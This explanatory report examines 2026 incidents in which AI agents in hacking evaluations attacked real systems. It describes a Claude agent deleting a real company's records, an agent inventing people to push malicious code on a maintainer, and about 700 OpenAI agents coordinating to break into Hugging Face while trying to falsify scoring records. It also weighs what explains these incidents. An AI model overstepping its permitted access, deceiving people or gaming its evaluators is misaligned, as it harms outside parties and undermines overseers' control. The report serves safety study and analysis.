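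Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the challenge and that the deception was a by-product. Nothing in the goal ruled out deceiving the maintainer, and the maintainer's approval would have been useful to the agent, so this case fits the argument more closely than one where an agent edits a test.

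Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

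Mythos 5 also looked for money, though only enough for one purchase. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and stopped looking for money. Money was useful in the exercise only as a means, so this is a small example of the instrumental incentive that Omohundro predicted.

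AISI later studied similar behaviour in simulations, where no real company could be harmed. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.

OpenAI, however, reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

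Researchers can use simulations to measure how often a model acts harmfully without endangering anyone, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were correct, the result doesn't show what they would do to a real company.

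### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents involved hundreds of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. To prove that it succeeded, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data hidden inside the software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

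The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag by any other route, but OpenAI scored agents only on whether they got the flag. Many of the tasks also had no honest solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to exchange messages and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

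But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. So they looked for ways to get past this check, which OpenAI had not included, by falsifying the record or interfering with the scoring.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the server units that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they launched part of the attack from a testing service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet.

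A few days before the break-in at Hugging Face, earlier agents also disrupted OpenAI's own systems. They sent so much traffic to the internal service that supplied their software packages that it stopped working. The agents had no reason to want the outage, which would only have hindered them. It was a side effect of heavy use, whereas the break-in was a means to an end.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. METR's account fits the evidence better. Agents that could already generate the flags had little use for stolen answers, but they were still trying to find out what the scorer would accept.

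As METR describes it, the incident closely matches the argument from misspecification. The agents pursued a passing score, which was a proxy for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. The score did not measure whether Hugging Face's systems stayed secure, and access to the company's servers was a resource that might help the agents raise their score. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but a false belief can give a system an instrumental reason to act as easily as a true one.

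The incident also resembles Arbital's chain of patches. The designers had forbidden other routes to the flag. The agents understood this and tried to disguise a forbidden route as the permitted one.

An AI system that maximises its score risks almost nothing by cheating on an impossible task. Suppose an honest attempt always scores 0, successful cheating scores 1, and cheating that gets caught scores 0. Cheating then has a higher expected score than an honest attempt even if it works only 1 percent of the time. If getting caught scored −1, cheating would have to work more than half the time to have the higher expected score.

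METR's reconstruction has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis, expects that others remain, and could not rule out deliberate deception. The broad outline is more reliable because OpenAI's report also describes the message board and the attack.

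### Other explanations

Behaviour that looks like a plan to raise a score can have a different cause. The main explanations each predict a different result if researchers change one feature of a test.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test was faulty | Make every task solvable by the intended route | Agents stop acting outside the task |
| The instructions invited the behaviour | State clearly which systems are off limits | Agents stay within the limits |
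| The model imitated stories about hackers | Put the same obstacle in a task unrelated to hacking | Agents stop trying to break through it |
| Training reinforced a habit | Make outside access useless for the score, and make this obvious | Agents seek access anyway |
| The agent was pursuing a score | Make the same change | Agents lose interest in access |

Faulty tests contributed heavily to this behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 percent of ExploitGym, but according to OpenAI they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within the set limits. But agents that had all the necessary instructions also acted against outsiders in other runs, so AISI concludes that the errors don't fully explain the behaviour.

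AISI gave its agents internet access and removed the filters in all 122 runs, and the agents acted against outsiders in only 10. The software developer Simon Willison considers the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising given these conditions, but internet access explains only how the agents were able to carry them out.

A faulty test also fits the argument from misspecification, because an agent that lacks what it needs to complete the task has a reason to seek resources outside the test. But the fault does not explain why an agent would break into a company when it could report that the task was impossible. Some tests may have made stopping difficult. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

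Incomplete instructions explain some cases better than others. All the agents in these incidents were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic's prompts didn't say which systems were in scope. To test whether this mattered, Anthropic edited the evidence in the recorded incidents and restarted its models from partway through. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so it seems to have attacked a real company partly because it assumed it had permission.

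Mythos 5 responded differently to a similar experiment. It had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which would make its actions harmless. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that they were real. This counts against the idea that the model was simply mistaken about being in a simulation.

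The instructions in ExploitGym were explicit, yet the agents tried to get around them. Wording can still have a large effect. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software its customers get. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. When tens of thousands of agents are running, even a low rate of attacks can produce a serious incident.

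Language models learn from text that contains many stories about hackers, so a hacking exercise could plausibly prompt a model to imitate one. OpenAI's training records give a reason to doubt that imitation is the whole explanation. In May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files it could not open. It tried to break through the restriction on its internet access, though the task did not involve hacking. Another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note asking other agents to upload it.

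OpenAI reports that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that led the attack. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. The increase suggests that rewards strengthened the tendency, although the model could have learned the idea from ordinary text.

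This doesn't show whether the agents were planning or following a habit. A model rewarded for probing its surroundings whenever it gets stuck might keep doing so without comparing the results of different plans. Cooperation could also be a habit. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they learned to improvise message boards from that training.

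Some of the behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of an individual score and is better explained by a trained habit of cooperation. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many already believed that they could not pass and so had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. METR also notes a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers".

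Other behaviour looks more like planning. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it had information that would help them, divided the work and changed their methods when one failed. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might connect to its own task, and it appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. METR is cautious about this example because the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

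Habit and planning can also work together. Training may make a model likely to consider forbidden routes, and the model may then choose among them based on what each is likely to achieve. That would be enough to support premise 2. To test whether habit or planning better explains the attacks, researchers could tell ExploitGym agents, truthfully, that the flag alone earns full marks. Agents pursuing the score should then submit the flag without attacking Hugging Face. If they attacked it anyway, habit would be the better explanation.

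Researchers can't establish why a model acted just by reading what it wrote. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this claim. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the record, they were much more likely to recognise the targets as real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

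Anthropic checked whether training rewards had caused this bias. It found some biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not become more common during training. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the bias on a separate test. This evidence suggests that the behavior developed differently in Anthropic's models than in OpenAI's, although models from both companies attacked outsiders while pursuing their tasks.

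### How far this is from seizing physical resources

These agents acquired computing power, credentials and access. These are resources in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense, but they are much easier to take back than land, factories or power stations, none of which the agents took. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Throughout the attack, the agents depended on machines that OpenAI owned and paid for.

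Their goals were also limited. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercises, and the agents on the message board were trying to pass particular tasks. A system with such a goal has no further use for a company's servers once it has a passing score. But agents that each needed only a single flag still broke into another company's production systems, because they found no ordinary way to succeed.

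To seize physical resources on a large scale, a system would have to keep itself running for much longer, control machinery and obtain supplies while people tried to stop it. The incidents are no evidence that current systems can do this, and Neyer's points about repairs and replacement parts still apply. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that limited capability was a more important barrier than alignment to a catastrophic loss of control, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

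METR also found it reassuring that the model's cheating was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later is a reason to be less confident. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged unusual activity by its agents in late June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.
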